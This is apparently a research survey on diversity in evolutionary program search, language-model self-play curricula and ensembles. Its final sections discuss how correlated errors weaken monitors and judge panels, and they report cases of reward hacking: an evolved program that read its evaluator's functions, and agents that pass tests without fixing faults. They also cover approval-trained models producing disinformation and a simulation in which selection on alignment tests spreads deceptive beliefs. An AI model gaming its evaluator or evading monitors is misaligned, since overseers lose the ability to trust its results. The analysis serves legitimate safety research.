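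No harness was reliably best, and versions close to the full OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler ones. Keeping a larger set of top programs brought no significant gain by itself. Occasionally picking a parent from the whole history helped in some combinations and hurt in others. Still, some light exploration could improve results across the whole set of combinations, so the greedy search isn't always enough.

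### Why the findings differ

The results depend heavily on which solutions the programs can express. One of the nine problems is to find the lowest bound obtainable from a certain family of functions. Every method, including AlphaEvolve, improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed a larger family and made it easier to optimize, all three of their methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. If every search method reaches the same limit, comparing them can't show how much diversity helps.

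The sets problem seems to have a similar trap. Hill Sampling, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve all stopped at 1.1095. Beck and colleagues noticed that their starting program considered only numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets contain numbers in the millions. They removed that program, told a different model what good sets look like and allowed more running time, and the search then reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score. Niching would not have helped the earlier search, because it started in the wrong place and nothing pushed it to leave.

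Prompts also contain a lot of the knowledge. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing in all three runs with its usual expert hints. The same hints made both simple methods worse, probably because they were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

Evaluation budgets matter because only some methods try to save evaluations. ShinkaEvolve's original circle-packing result took 150 programs, while Hill Sampling's took 14 rounds of 512, or 7,168. The second approach is impractical for a developer whose evaluator takes an hour per program. But ShinkaEvolve still lost on the contest problems, where every method got only 50 programs, so a small budget alone doesn't justify its complexity.

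As in MAP-Elites archives, noise exaggerates the best score that a search finds. Gideoni and colleagues also searched for scaffolds, programs that combine several model calls to answer competition math questions. Their estimates imply that the measured accuracy of a scaffold tested three times on 30 questions has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then look about 5 points better than it is. With ten evaluations instead of three, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling. Asking a model each question ten times and taking the most common answer did better than both scaffolds.

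The strength of the model affects what the search must provide. LEVI's small model needed help to leave its usual solution to the load-balancing problem, but did slightly better alone on transaction scheduling. Switching Hill Sampling to another model improved its overlap result without any change to the search. Peng and colleagues kept the archive and islands fixed but let the model run its own experiments between evaluations, which produced better programs on two design tasks with all three models they tried.

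### An ablation worth running

These disagreements suggest building the search up in steps, on the developer's own problem and with the model they plan to use.

| Version | What it adds to the one before |
|---|---|
| Independent sampling | Starting point |
| Prompts with random working programs | Feedback without selection |
| Edits of the best program only | Selection |
| Some parents from the whole history | Exploration |
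| Archive with randomly assigned cells | Protected places for weaker programs |
| Same archive with real descriptors | Protection for programs that differ |
| Islands and rejection of near-duplicates | The rest of the machinery |

Comparing the archive that uses real descriptors with the one that uses random cells is the most direct test of whether diversity helps. Both archives have the same number of cells and choose parents in the same way, but with random cells a near-copy can take a place as easily as a new algorithm can. If real descriptors don't improve the result, either the archive helped by weakening selection or the descriptors measure the wrong thing.

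All versions need the same prompt, starting program, evaluator and time limits. The developer should also give each version the same budget of money or evaluations, whichever is scarce, and record the best score throughout the search, since the versions' ranking may change as the search gets longer. If the evaluator is noisy, the final programs need fresh tests.

Five runs per version is a sensible minimum. If two versions are equally good, every run of one will beat every run of the other less than 1% of the time with five runs each, compared with 10% with three. At $20 a run, seven versions would cost $700 per problem. Gupta and colleagues ran their starting version 30 or 100 times for each combination to learn how much luck alone could change the result.

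A developer without the budget for this can use another of their findings, that early progress predicts the final score. They started several harnesses, stopped the weakest partway through and gave the remaining budget to the others. This beat both picking one harness at random and running several to the end.

If the developer wants a varied collection of programs, as in Core War, the same versions are still worth comparing, but by coverage above a minimum score instead of by best score. Coverage should be measured with a descriptor that none of the searches used.

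## Language models trained on generated problems

In program search, the developer supplies the problem and a language model writes solutions. A developer who runs out of training problems can have a language model write those too. One model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, learns to solve them. A single model can also play both roles with different prompts. The solver practices only on what the proposer writes, so it learns little more if the problems become too similar.

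### How the loop works

Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, uses one model in both roles and checks its work by running Python code. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program to get the correct output. The system rejects programs that crash or give different outputs on repeated runs.
3. The solver makes several attempts to work out the output. In other tasks, it has to find a suitable input or reconstruct the program.
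4. Reinforcement learning updates the solver based on how many attempts were correct, and the proposer based on how difficult the problem was.

The proposer's usual reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if all attempts succeed or all fail. A problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns 0.75.

R-Zero, another 2025 system, trains separate proposer and solver models on math problems in ordinary language, without a program to check the answers. It treats the solver's most common answer to a problem as correct. The proposer's reward is min(*s*, 1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that give this answer, so the reward is highest when half of them do.

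### How a reward for difficulty narrows the problems

Both rewards depend on how often the solver succeeds or how often its answers agree, not on what the solver learns from the problem. Once the proposer finds a type of problem that earns a high reward, reinforcement learning trains it to generate that type more often.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed this in a long experiment on computer-checked proofs. The proposer model was given a theorem that the solver couldn't yet prove and wrote an easier, related one. A third model, the guide, scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity. Without the guide, more than 80% of the generated theorems eventually had conclusions made of several alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the target theorems. The solver also had more usable problems to train on without the guide,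 but it proved fewer targets. Its projected final success rate was 65.5% without the guide and 67.1% with it, a small gap given that the projections were uncertain by about one percentage point.

Freezing the proposer prevents this drift, but the solver soon learned to solve most of the problems the frozen proposer could write. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) also leaves the proposer untrained, but keeps selecting and rewriting the proposer's problems to match the solver's current ability.

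A reward for difficulty may add little even before it causes a collapse. *CompassPlay* (2026) compared Absolute Zero with a version that trained only the solver. With the difficulty reward, average coding accuracy was 56.9%, up from 55.0% without it, but accuracy on math, which the generated problems didn't cover, was 47.7%, compared with 48.0% without it. The solver-only version ran only once. The study's own reward favors problems whose training updates point in the same direction as updates from a small set of reference problems, and it reached 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on math. In a theorem-proving version, however, the proposer could see the reference theorem, and up to 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies of it. A penalty for similarity reduced the copying.

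The solver's training score can be high during a collapse because it covers only the proposer's own problems. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained a single Absolute Zero agent as a baseline. The agent learned to solve nearly every problem it proposed, but its programs kept getting simpler, and by step 100 one of them only multiplied a number by three.

A reward for difficulty can lead to easy problems, possibly because the proposer loses a full point for an invalid problem but gets zero for a trivial one. Suppose a harder type of problem earns 0.3 when valid but is invalid a quarter of the time. Its average reward is 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 = −0.025, so the proposer does better with a trivial problem.

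A solver's reward can even rise as it loses the ability to solve problems. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) rewarded a solver when its answers agreed with each other. Without the check in step 2, its reward came close to the maximum within about 200 steps, while its accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%. The same rewards led to 67% accuracy when the check was in place. Many open-ended subjects have no equivalent check, and *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists the loss of task diversity in those subjects as an open research question.

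### PopuLoRA's teachers and students

PopuLoRA replaces the single agent with a population of proposers, called teachers, and a population of solvers, called students. Each member is an adapter, a small set of weights added to a shared, frozen base model with 7 billion weights. Unlike Xu and colleagues' eight language models, which learned from a fixed set of problems, the members set problems for each other.

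The main experiment had four teachers and four students and ran for 200 steps. At each step, the program paired each teacher with one student, using skill ratings to favor even matches. The teacher wrote 72 problems, and the student attempted each one eight times. The student gained 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.5 or 1 for a wrong or badly formatted one. The teacher's reward was the fraction of attempts that failed, or zero if they all failed.

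Every ten steps, the program replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each group (one teacher and one student) with children of highly rated members. Some children are mutated copies, made by adding noise to one parent's adapter or deleting parts of it, and others combine two parents' adapters.

The students' success rates rose and fell as each side caught up with the other, and the teachers' programs became more complex over time. The table shows accuracy on tests that no member had trained on. The populations' figures are averages over all students. LiveCodeBench, one of the three coding tests, uses recent programming-contest problems.

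| Training | LiveCodeBench | Coding average | Math average | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.3% | 53.9% | 32.3% | 38.8% |
| Single agent | 16.5% | 54.5% | 37.1% | 42.3% |
| 1 teacher, 1 student | 17.3% | 57.1% | 40.4% | 45.4% |
| 4 teachers, 4 students | 27.4% | 58.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| 8 teachers, 8 students (100 steps) | 20.9% | 56.8% | 36.4% | 42.5% |

### What the population adds

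One teacher and one student were enough to avoid the single agent's collapse, even though they used the same reward formula. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the roles is the main reason for the improvement.

Going from one pair to four raised the overall average by only 0.1 points. The LiveCodeBench score rose by ten points, but the average on the other nine tests fell from 48.5% for the single pair's student to 47.5% for the four students. The largest population trained for half as long, so its lower scores don't show that adding members hurts performance.

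The LiveCodeBench gain is large, and all eight members of the middle population shared it. But these aren't eight independent confirmations, because the members trained on each other's problems and were probably related. The study doesn't report lineages, but if each child had one parent and all members were equally good, it would take nine replacements on average for all four teachers to descend from a single teacher, and the run had time for about twenty. Selecting highly rated parents and combining adapters would both spread ancestry faster.

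The population also used more computation. Each of its eight adapters trained as much as the single agent did, so the population made eight times as many updates. Because the adapters shared a base model, the running time was only 1.31 times the single agent's.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also report that the population's problems kept filling new cells of a grid based on code structure, while the single agent's coverage leveled off. But four teachers write four times as many problems per step as one, and the study calculated coverage differently for the single agent. Training four separate pairs, with no matching or replacement between them, would show how much the population itself contributes.

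### Two illusions of diversity

R-Zero already penalizes repetition. It groups similarly worded questions in each batch and subtracts a penalty proportional to the size of the group. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that this penalty fell during training while the questions became more repetitive. They describe two ways in which the measure misleads:

- **Local diversity illusion:** The questions in a batch differ from each other but repeat questions from earlier rounds, which the penalty doesn't take into account.
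- **Surface diversity illusion:** The wording differs but the solution is the same. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels may require the same pair of equations.

For the first problem, R-Diverse stores earlier questions and penalizes new ones that resemble them:

P = ½ max(0, *m* − 0.5) + ½ max(0, *a* − 0.25)

where *m* is the similarity to the closest stored question and *a* is the average similarity to all of them. A question with *m* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.35 has a penalty of 0.25, half of the most it could earn for difficulty. Stored questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set, so that it doesn't forget old skills.

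For the second problem, a coding model translates every question into a short program with generic variable names. R-Diverse then compares the programs instead of the wording.

With a 4-billion-weight model, R-Zero's average math score peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. R-Diverse reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. It reached 49.9 without the penalty for resembling stored questions and 50.5 without the comparison of programs, so both remedies seem to help.

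Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether new questions were equivalent to earlier ones. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% with R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% with R-Diverse. R-Diverse's questions were still suitably difficult, since each round's solver answered between 47% and 50.5% of the next round's questions correctly.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) also tracks which kinds of question the proposer has covered across rounds. Its method beat R-Zero by about four points on one set of competition problems.

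### Blocking part of the vocabulary

Another way to stop a proposer from reusing a template is to block some of the words the template needs. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) describes randomly blocking 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens, the pieces of text it builds sentences from. Tokens needed for formatting were exempt, and each batch had a new random set. If a template needs ten particular tokens and each has a 75% chance of being available, the proposer can use the template in only about 6% of batches (0.75¹⁰).

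R-Zero was trained for five rounds with and without this change. Without it, nearly all the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat despite the narrowing. The table shows the solver's average accuracy on six math tests. The entropy controls are two existing methods that limit how quickly the proposer's choices become predictable.

| Proposer training | 4B model | 8B model |
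|---|---|---|
| None (untrained solver) | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| R-Zero | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| R-Zero with entropy controls | 37.0% and 38.7% | 41.6% and 41.5% |
| 15% of tokens blocked | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% of tokens blocked | 36.5% | 43.8% |

Blocking 25% of tokens raised the Vendi score of the questions by about 15 at both model sizes but helped only the larger solver, so more variety doesn't guarantee a better solver. Dineen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity to write good problems without the blocked tokens. Dropout also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when an 8B proposer wrote problems for a 4B solver.

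The 4.4-point gain at 8B has other possible explanations. More than four-fifths of it comes from three competitions with only 30 or 40 problems each. Dropout also produced 1,408 problems of suitable difficulty in the final round, compared with 510 without it, so the solver had more to train on. Some of the variety came from faulty problems, and among problems with correct answers, the 8B proposer's lead in Vendi score was only 2.8.

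In a cleaner test, the researchers took the final problems from the 8B runs, kept those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model trained on problems written with dropout reached 41.3% accuracy, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on problems from ordinary R-Zero. This supports the claim that dropout improved the problems themselves, whether by making them more varied or in some other way.

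### What pass@k measures

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the solver's own answers. Researchers often look for this by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If *c* of *n* attempts at a question are correct, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all wrong.

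Suppose one model solves each of two questions half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per question, the first model's pass@10 is 99.9% and the second's is still 50%. A drop in pass@*k* at large *k* therefore suggests that a model can no longer solve some questions.

A high pass@*k* is weak evidence of variety, though, because a question counts as solved whether the correct attempts use one method or many. The earlier test of RePPO's language models had the same limitation, since it counted the problems solved in 40 attempts.

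*ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) reports both pass@*k* and U@*k*, the average number of different correct strategies among *k* attempts. The task is turning questions into database queries, and a strategy is defined by the structure of the query. With 128 attempts, the paper's method and a competing method, MaxRL, had similar pass@128 scores (74.8% and 73.7%), but the paper's method produced 9.1 strategies per question and MaxRL produced 6.2.

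A query's structure is an imperfect measure of its strategy. In one of the study's examples, a query counts as a separate strategy partly because it sorts rows that all have the same value. Queries can also return the right result from the test database by accident.

### Replaying an archive during training

Moussa and colleagues' method, EliteReplay, builds an archive with MAP-Elites before any training. For each of 1,000 questions, the base model writes eight queries and then 64 more, each aimed at a particular approach. The archive keeps the shortest correct query of each kind. This search raised the number of filled cells from 1,132 to 2,708, and 1,500 of the stored queries became the replay set.

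Reinforcement learning then runs as usual, except that the model also practices reproducing stored queries. The combined loss is

L = 0.95 × L(reinforcement learning) + 0.05 × L(replay)

On BIRD, a standard set of database questions, the base model had a pass@1 of 25.3% and a pass@128 of 73.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning more than doubled pass@1 but lowered pass@128 to 67.9%, and the trained model used only 3.0 strategies per question. The table compares three ways of adding stored queries.

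| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 | Strategies in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on the archive, then reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with replay of ordinary samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with replay of the archive | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |

The first row shows that practicing on varied solutions beforehand doesn't preserve them, because later reinforcement learning removes them. Most of the benefit comes from replay during training. Replaying even ordinary correct samples from the base model raised the number of strategies from 3.0 to 7.4. The archive added another 1.7 but didn't improve pass@128.

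The reliability came from reinforcement learning. Practice on the archive alone gave a pass@128 of 74.6%, but a pass@1 no higher than 37%. Replay during reinforcement learning lowered pass@1, which was highest in the version without it.

A test with ambiguous questions shows a practical use for the variety, and its results don't depend on how the researchers define a strategy. Each question had two valid readings, and a model succeeded if its 128 attempts included a correct query for both. The base model succeeded on 37.0% of questions, compared with 27.0% after training with EliteReplay, 14.2% with the best competing method and 4.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning. EliteReplay thus prevented much of the loss, but the trained model still covered both readings less often than the base model.

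## Diversity and the coverage of alignment-relevant behavior

People who argue that diversity makes AI safer may mean any of three things:

- A diverse population shows developers more of the behavior that training can produce.
- A diverse set of tests finds more of the ways in which a system fails.
- A system built from diverse models is less likely to fail all at once.

Developers need separate evidence that a population is varied, that their tests cover a wide range of behavior, and that the models make different mistakes. They can run varied tests on a single agent, but they learn little from a varied population if every member takes the same narrow tests. Even if developers observe many behaviors across a population, its models may all make the same mistakes.

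### Agents that score the same for different reasons

Several rules often fit the training data equally well. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describe a classifier trained on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. It can get every photo right by recognizing either the animal or the background. The two rules differ only on photos missing from the training set, such as a cow on sand, so no score on similar data can separate them. The paper also cites a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place, so a classifier could learn to look for the drain and miss untreated patients.

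An agent trained to repair software could likewise learn to fix the fault or only to pass the tests. A developer who keeps only the top scorer sees one of these behaviors, and which one may be a matter of luck. This is the best argument for looking at a population. Its members can behave very differently even when their scores are nearly equal, as the hundred BERT models described earlier did.

The simplest way to see more outcomes is to repeat the training run. If a behavior appears in 5% of runs, 20 independent runs have a 64% chance of showing it at least once, and reaching a 95% chance takes 59 runs. But repeated runs share the same biases. Lee and colleagues point out that every member of an ordinary ensemble tends to rely on simple, obvious features. For example, if grass is easier to recognize than cows, a hundred runs may all produce models that detect grass instead of cows.

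### Training predictors to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, looks for the less obvious rules deliberately:

1. One network with several outputs, called heads, learns the labeled training data. Every head has to fit these data well.
2. The heads also make predictions on unlabeled examples from the setting where the developer plans to use the classifier. Training penalizes two heads if one's predictions there carry information about the other's.
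3. The developer labels a few of the examples on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

During the first two steps, training minimizes

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ)

where L is a head's error on the training data, I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled data, and R discourages a head from giving every example the same label.

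Mutual information works better here than plain disagreement. Suppose the unlabeled photos show cows and camels on grass and sand in equal numbers. Knowing the animal detector's answer then doesn't help predict the background detector's answer, so their mutual information is zero. A head that gave the opposite answer to the animal detector on every photo would be using exactly the same feature. Its mutual information with the animal detector would be log 2, as high as an exact copy's.

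Waterbirds is an image task in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. When the developer had no labels for that clue, DivDis improved accuracy by over 15% on the group of images where accuracy was lowest. In tasks where the misleading clue matched the correct label perfectly during training, DivDis did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

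The unlabeled examples have to include the ambiguous cases. With only ordinary photos, the animal and background detectors would agree everywhere, and the penalty would push the heads toward some other difference. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) similarly tries to spread an ensemble over all the solutions that fit the training data, so that at least one member is close to the right solution. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) builds on that method but doesn't need a separate set of unfamiliar examples.

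A varied set of predictors may contain the right one, but variety alone doesn't identify it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with predictors that use a language model's internal activity to judge whether statements are true, without any correct labels. In one test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many different directions in the model's activity. But ensembles didn't help reliably on the other tests, and combining predictions can't replace the labels that DivDis uses to choose a head.

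These experiments all used classifiers. To apply the same idea to agents, a developer would have to write ambiguous situations, such as one where an agent could edit the tests unnoticed, and reward agents for acting differently in them. Rewarding differences in style wouldn't be enough, since RePPO's language models differed mostly in presentation.

Training agents to disagree could also create behavior that ordinary training would never produce. If an agent trained this way cheats, that shows cheating is compatible with a high score, but not how often ordinary training leads to it. Estimating that frequency still takes independent runs of ordinary training.

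### What EvoPref's coverage measures

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses an archive to align a language model. Like PopuLoRA, it evolves a population of adapters on top of one frozen model. Each adapter receives three scores: helpfulness from a reward model, harmlessness from a safety classifier, and honesty from 100 questions in a truthfulness benchmark. Selection favors adapters that no other adapter beats on all three scores and, among those, the ones with unusual combinations of scores. The archive divides each score into ten ranges, which gives 1,000 cells.

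Median coverage was 82.5% with the archive and 71.2% without it. Guo and colleagues sorted prompts into 50 clusters and counted a cluster as covered if accuracy on its prompts exceeded 60%. Coverage here is therefore the share of clusters that meet this threshold, not the share of archive cells with an occupant. Without the archive, the median fell from about 41 covered clusters to about 36.

This is good evidence that the archive helped the system satisfy a wider range of preferences, but not that developers saw more of what training can produce. An adapter that misbehaved in a new way wouldn't raise this measure and might lower it.

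The medians of 82.5% and 71.2% cannot come from simple counts out of 50. Such counts change in steps of two percentage points, so the median of 30 runs would be a whole number. The calculation must include further averaging, perhaps over adapters or repeated samples, which makes it harder to tell whether the figures describe the whole archive or a typical member.

The final archives held about 187 adapters on average, and 23% of these had combinations of scores that no run of the standard gradient methods had reached. Some adapters scored above 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.76 for harmlessness, while others scored above 0.95 for harmlessness and 0.72 for helpfulness. Developers can use this range to see how much of one goal they would give up to gain more of another. But the archive's cells are defined only by the three scores, so the archive keeps just one of two adapters with equal scores,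 even if they behave very differently.

### Varied tests for one system

Testing one agent in many situations usually takes much less compute than training many agents, and quality-diversity search can generate the tests. Suppose a developer wants to know when a self-driving car fails to stop for pedestrians. Each member of the population is a simulated street scene instead of a car. A scene's fitness is higher the closer the car comes to hitting someone, and its descriptor might be the pedestrian's speed and the amount of light. The program alters stored scenes and keeps the one with the highest fitness in each cell.

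An ordinary search for the worst crash may find one weakness and then keep producing versions of it. A search that fills an archive also has to look for failures with slow pedestrians at noon and fast ones at night. A scenario that produces a near miss at dusk may lead the search to one that produces a collision after dark, so the stepping-stone argument also applies to tests. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* and MADRID apply this kind of search to trained agents.

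Random tests easily miss rare faults. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked five coding tools, running 23 models, to write programs from a 1980s specification for a missile-launch decision. They kept 48 programs that passed 200 random tests. In a million further tests, 21 of the 48 failed at least once, many of them on a little over 400 inputs. A program that fails 419 tests per million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

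Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain the points. A search that keeps an archive of tests sorted by the triangle's shape, and gives higher fitness to circle sizes close to the borderline, would focus on cases where this mistake changes the answer.

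In this example, hundreds of inputs exposed the same error, so the number of failing tests can be larger than the number of faults. Failures in different cells of a grid can also share one cause. If the car's camera fails whenever the road is wet, a grid of pedestrian speed and light may show failures in every cell without revealing that cause. The developer still has to group failures by cause and repeat simulated failures in more realistic conditions.

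In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that archive search had higher coverage than competing methods on two language models, but lower coverage than one of those methods on a third.

### Models that make the same mistakes

If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. This is the appeal of building a system from different models. But if a proportion *p* of actions slips past each monitor and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss is

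*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If each monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions (*p* = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.39, then 4.5% of dangerous actions get past both. That is better than the 10% that get past a single monitor, but much worse than the 1% that would get past two independent ones.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and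 Google on 568 questions. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which complicates the comparison.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem for oversight. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of judges gains from its size. The nine judges came from seven model families and decided how pairs of statements relate to each other. If the average correlation between *k* judges' errors is ρ, the panel has the statistical value of

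*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |

The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli used the correct answers to pick that judge. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI, so a developer might not have known which to choose. The correct answers were also majority opinions on questions that often divide people. There is stronger evidence that the judges' errors were correlated, since all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 MNLI questions, and independent judges would be expected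 to all be wrong on fewer than one.

These models are no longer the newest, but stronger judges may not be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so together they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier judges tested, even when they came from different providers. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

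### Programs that vote

Engineers tried to exploit software diversity long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several programs written from one specification run side by side and vote on each output. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models therefore helped, and the choice of models mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

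Ron and colleagues report a larger benefit. Their 48 programs averaged 387 failures each in a million tests, while majority votes among three programs averaged 131 failures. But over half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which the other two programs in the group can outvote.

The rest of their results are consistent with 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. Any trio that includes at least two of the 18 would then fail on all of these inputs. Such trios make up 31% of the total and account for almost all of the 131 remaining failures. The programs with this shared weakness came from different tools and used different programming languages. Voting removed unusual faults but gave no protection when two members of a trio had the same fault.

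### Shared weaknesses or hard questions?

Models may fail together just because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed leaderboard data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. The apparent excess agreement between models shrank sharply, and some correlations became slightly negative.

But the analysis estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot the models share can look like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation. The excess correlation between those same models rose as they added models from other companies, because some of the questions that had looked hard turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models. Kohli instead estimated difficulty from disagreement among people. Difficulty measured this way explained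 only 7% of the MNLI panel's shortfall compared with independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer division of the questions.

When models fail together, the system is less reliable, whatever the cause. If every monitor misses the same attack, for example, the attack succeeds. But the cause affects which remedy is likely to work. A differently built model may fix a shared blind spot but is less likely to help with a question that is hard for every model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits on reducing how often accurate predictors err together.

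### Every niche still selects on the proxy

A diversity method changes which members of a population compete with each other, but they usually still compete on the same score. If that score is a flawed proxy for what the developer wants, selection within each niche may favor the member that best exploits the flaw.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each with a true value and a measurement error. The two are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is their sum. The proxy then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected proxy score is 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6. Because value and error vary equally, each contributes half of that score on average.

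If we divide the candidates at random into 100 niches of ten and keep the best in each, the ones we keep average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

| Winner | Expected proxy score | Expected error | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Best of 10 in a niche | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Niches halve the expected error, but also the expected true value. They only weaken selection, which the developer could also do by comparing fewer candidates. The candidate with an expected error of 2.3 is still in the archive as the winner of its niche, so a developer who ships the archive's top scorer ships the same candidate as before.

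The archive becomes more useful if the developer has a second, better test, but in this example all the improvement comes from the test. With a perfect test of true value, the best of the 100 niche winners would have an expected value just over 3, and so would the best of the 100 highest scorers overall.

Real niches aren't random groups, which can help. If the proxy overrates every robot that slides along the ground by the same amount, and all the sliding robots share a niche, the error doesn't affect which of them wins. In the toy case, if members of a niche always had the same error, each winner would have an expected true value of 1.54 and the errors would average zero across niches. The developer would still have to avoid comparing niches by proxy score, because the highest-scoring niche would probably be one that the proxy overrates.

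The opposite happens when an exploit works for all kinds of programs. The cloud-scheduling program described earlier searched the running process for its evaluator's functions. If many kinds of programs could do the same, an archive might end up with a cheating version in every cell. Coverage would look excellent, and no ordinary descriptor would reveal the cheating.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a single proxy pushed models' behavior in a similar direction across different tasks. El and Zou trained two language models to win the approval of simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. A separate model checked the results for problems such as false product claims and disinformation. These problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. With one model and training method, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Both exceptions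 involved the other model, whose disinformation on social media decreased. The study didn't use niches, but it shows that keeping tasks separate offers little protection if audience approval decides what succeeds in each.

### Simulated selection by alignment tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what happens when developers repeatedly select models using an alignment test. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one value for how well it scores on the test and another for how much good or harm it does. A belief is deceptive if it scores well on the test but does harm. Models with better test scores are more likely to have descendants.

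When Eicher drew 10% of the initial beliefs from a mostly deceptive group, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these figures overstates the increase, because the 32% includes every belief that looks good but does harm, whichever group it came from. When deceptive, neutral and benign groups were equally common, the expected true value of the final models was about zero.

Mutation gave selection more variety to act on, which made it much more effective at raising test scores. Under the strongest selection, the average score was 0.70 without mutation and 0.96 with it. True value didn't improve, and with mutation it fell slightly as selection grew stronger.

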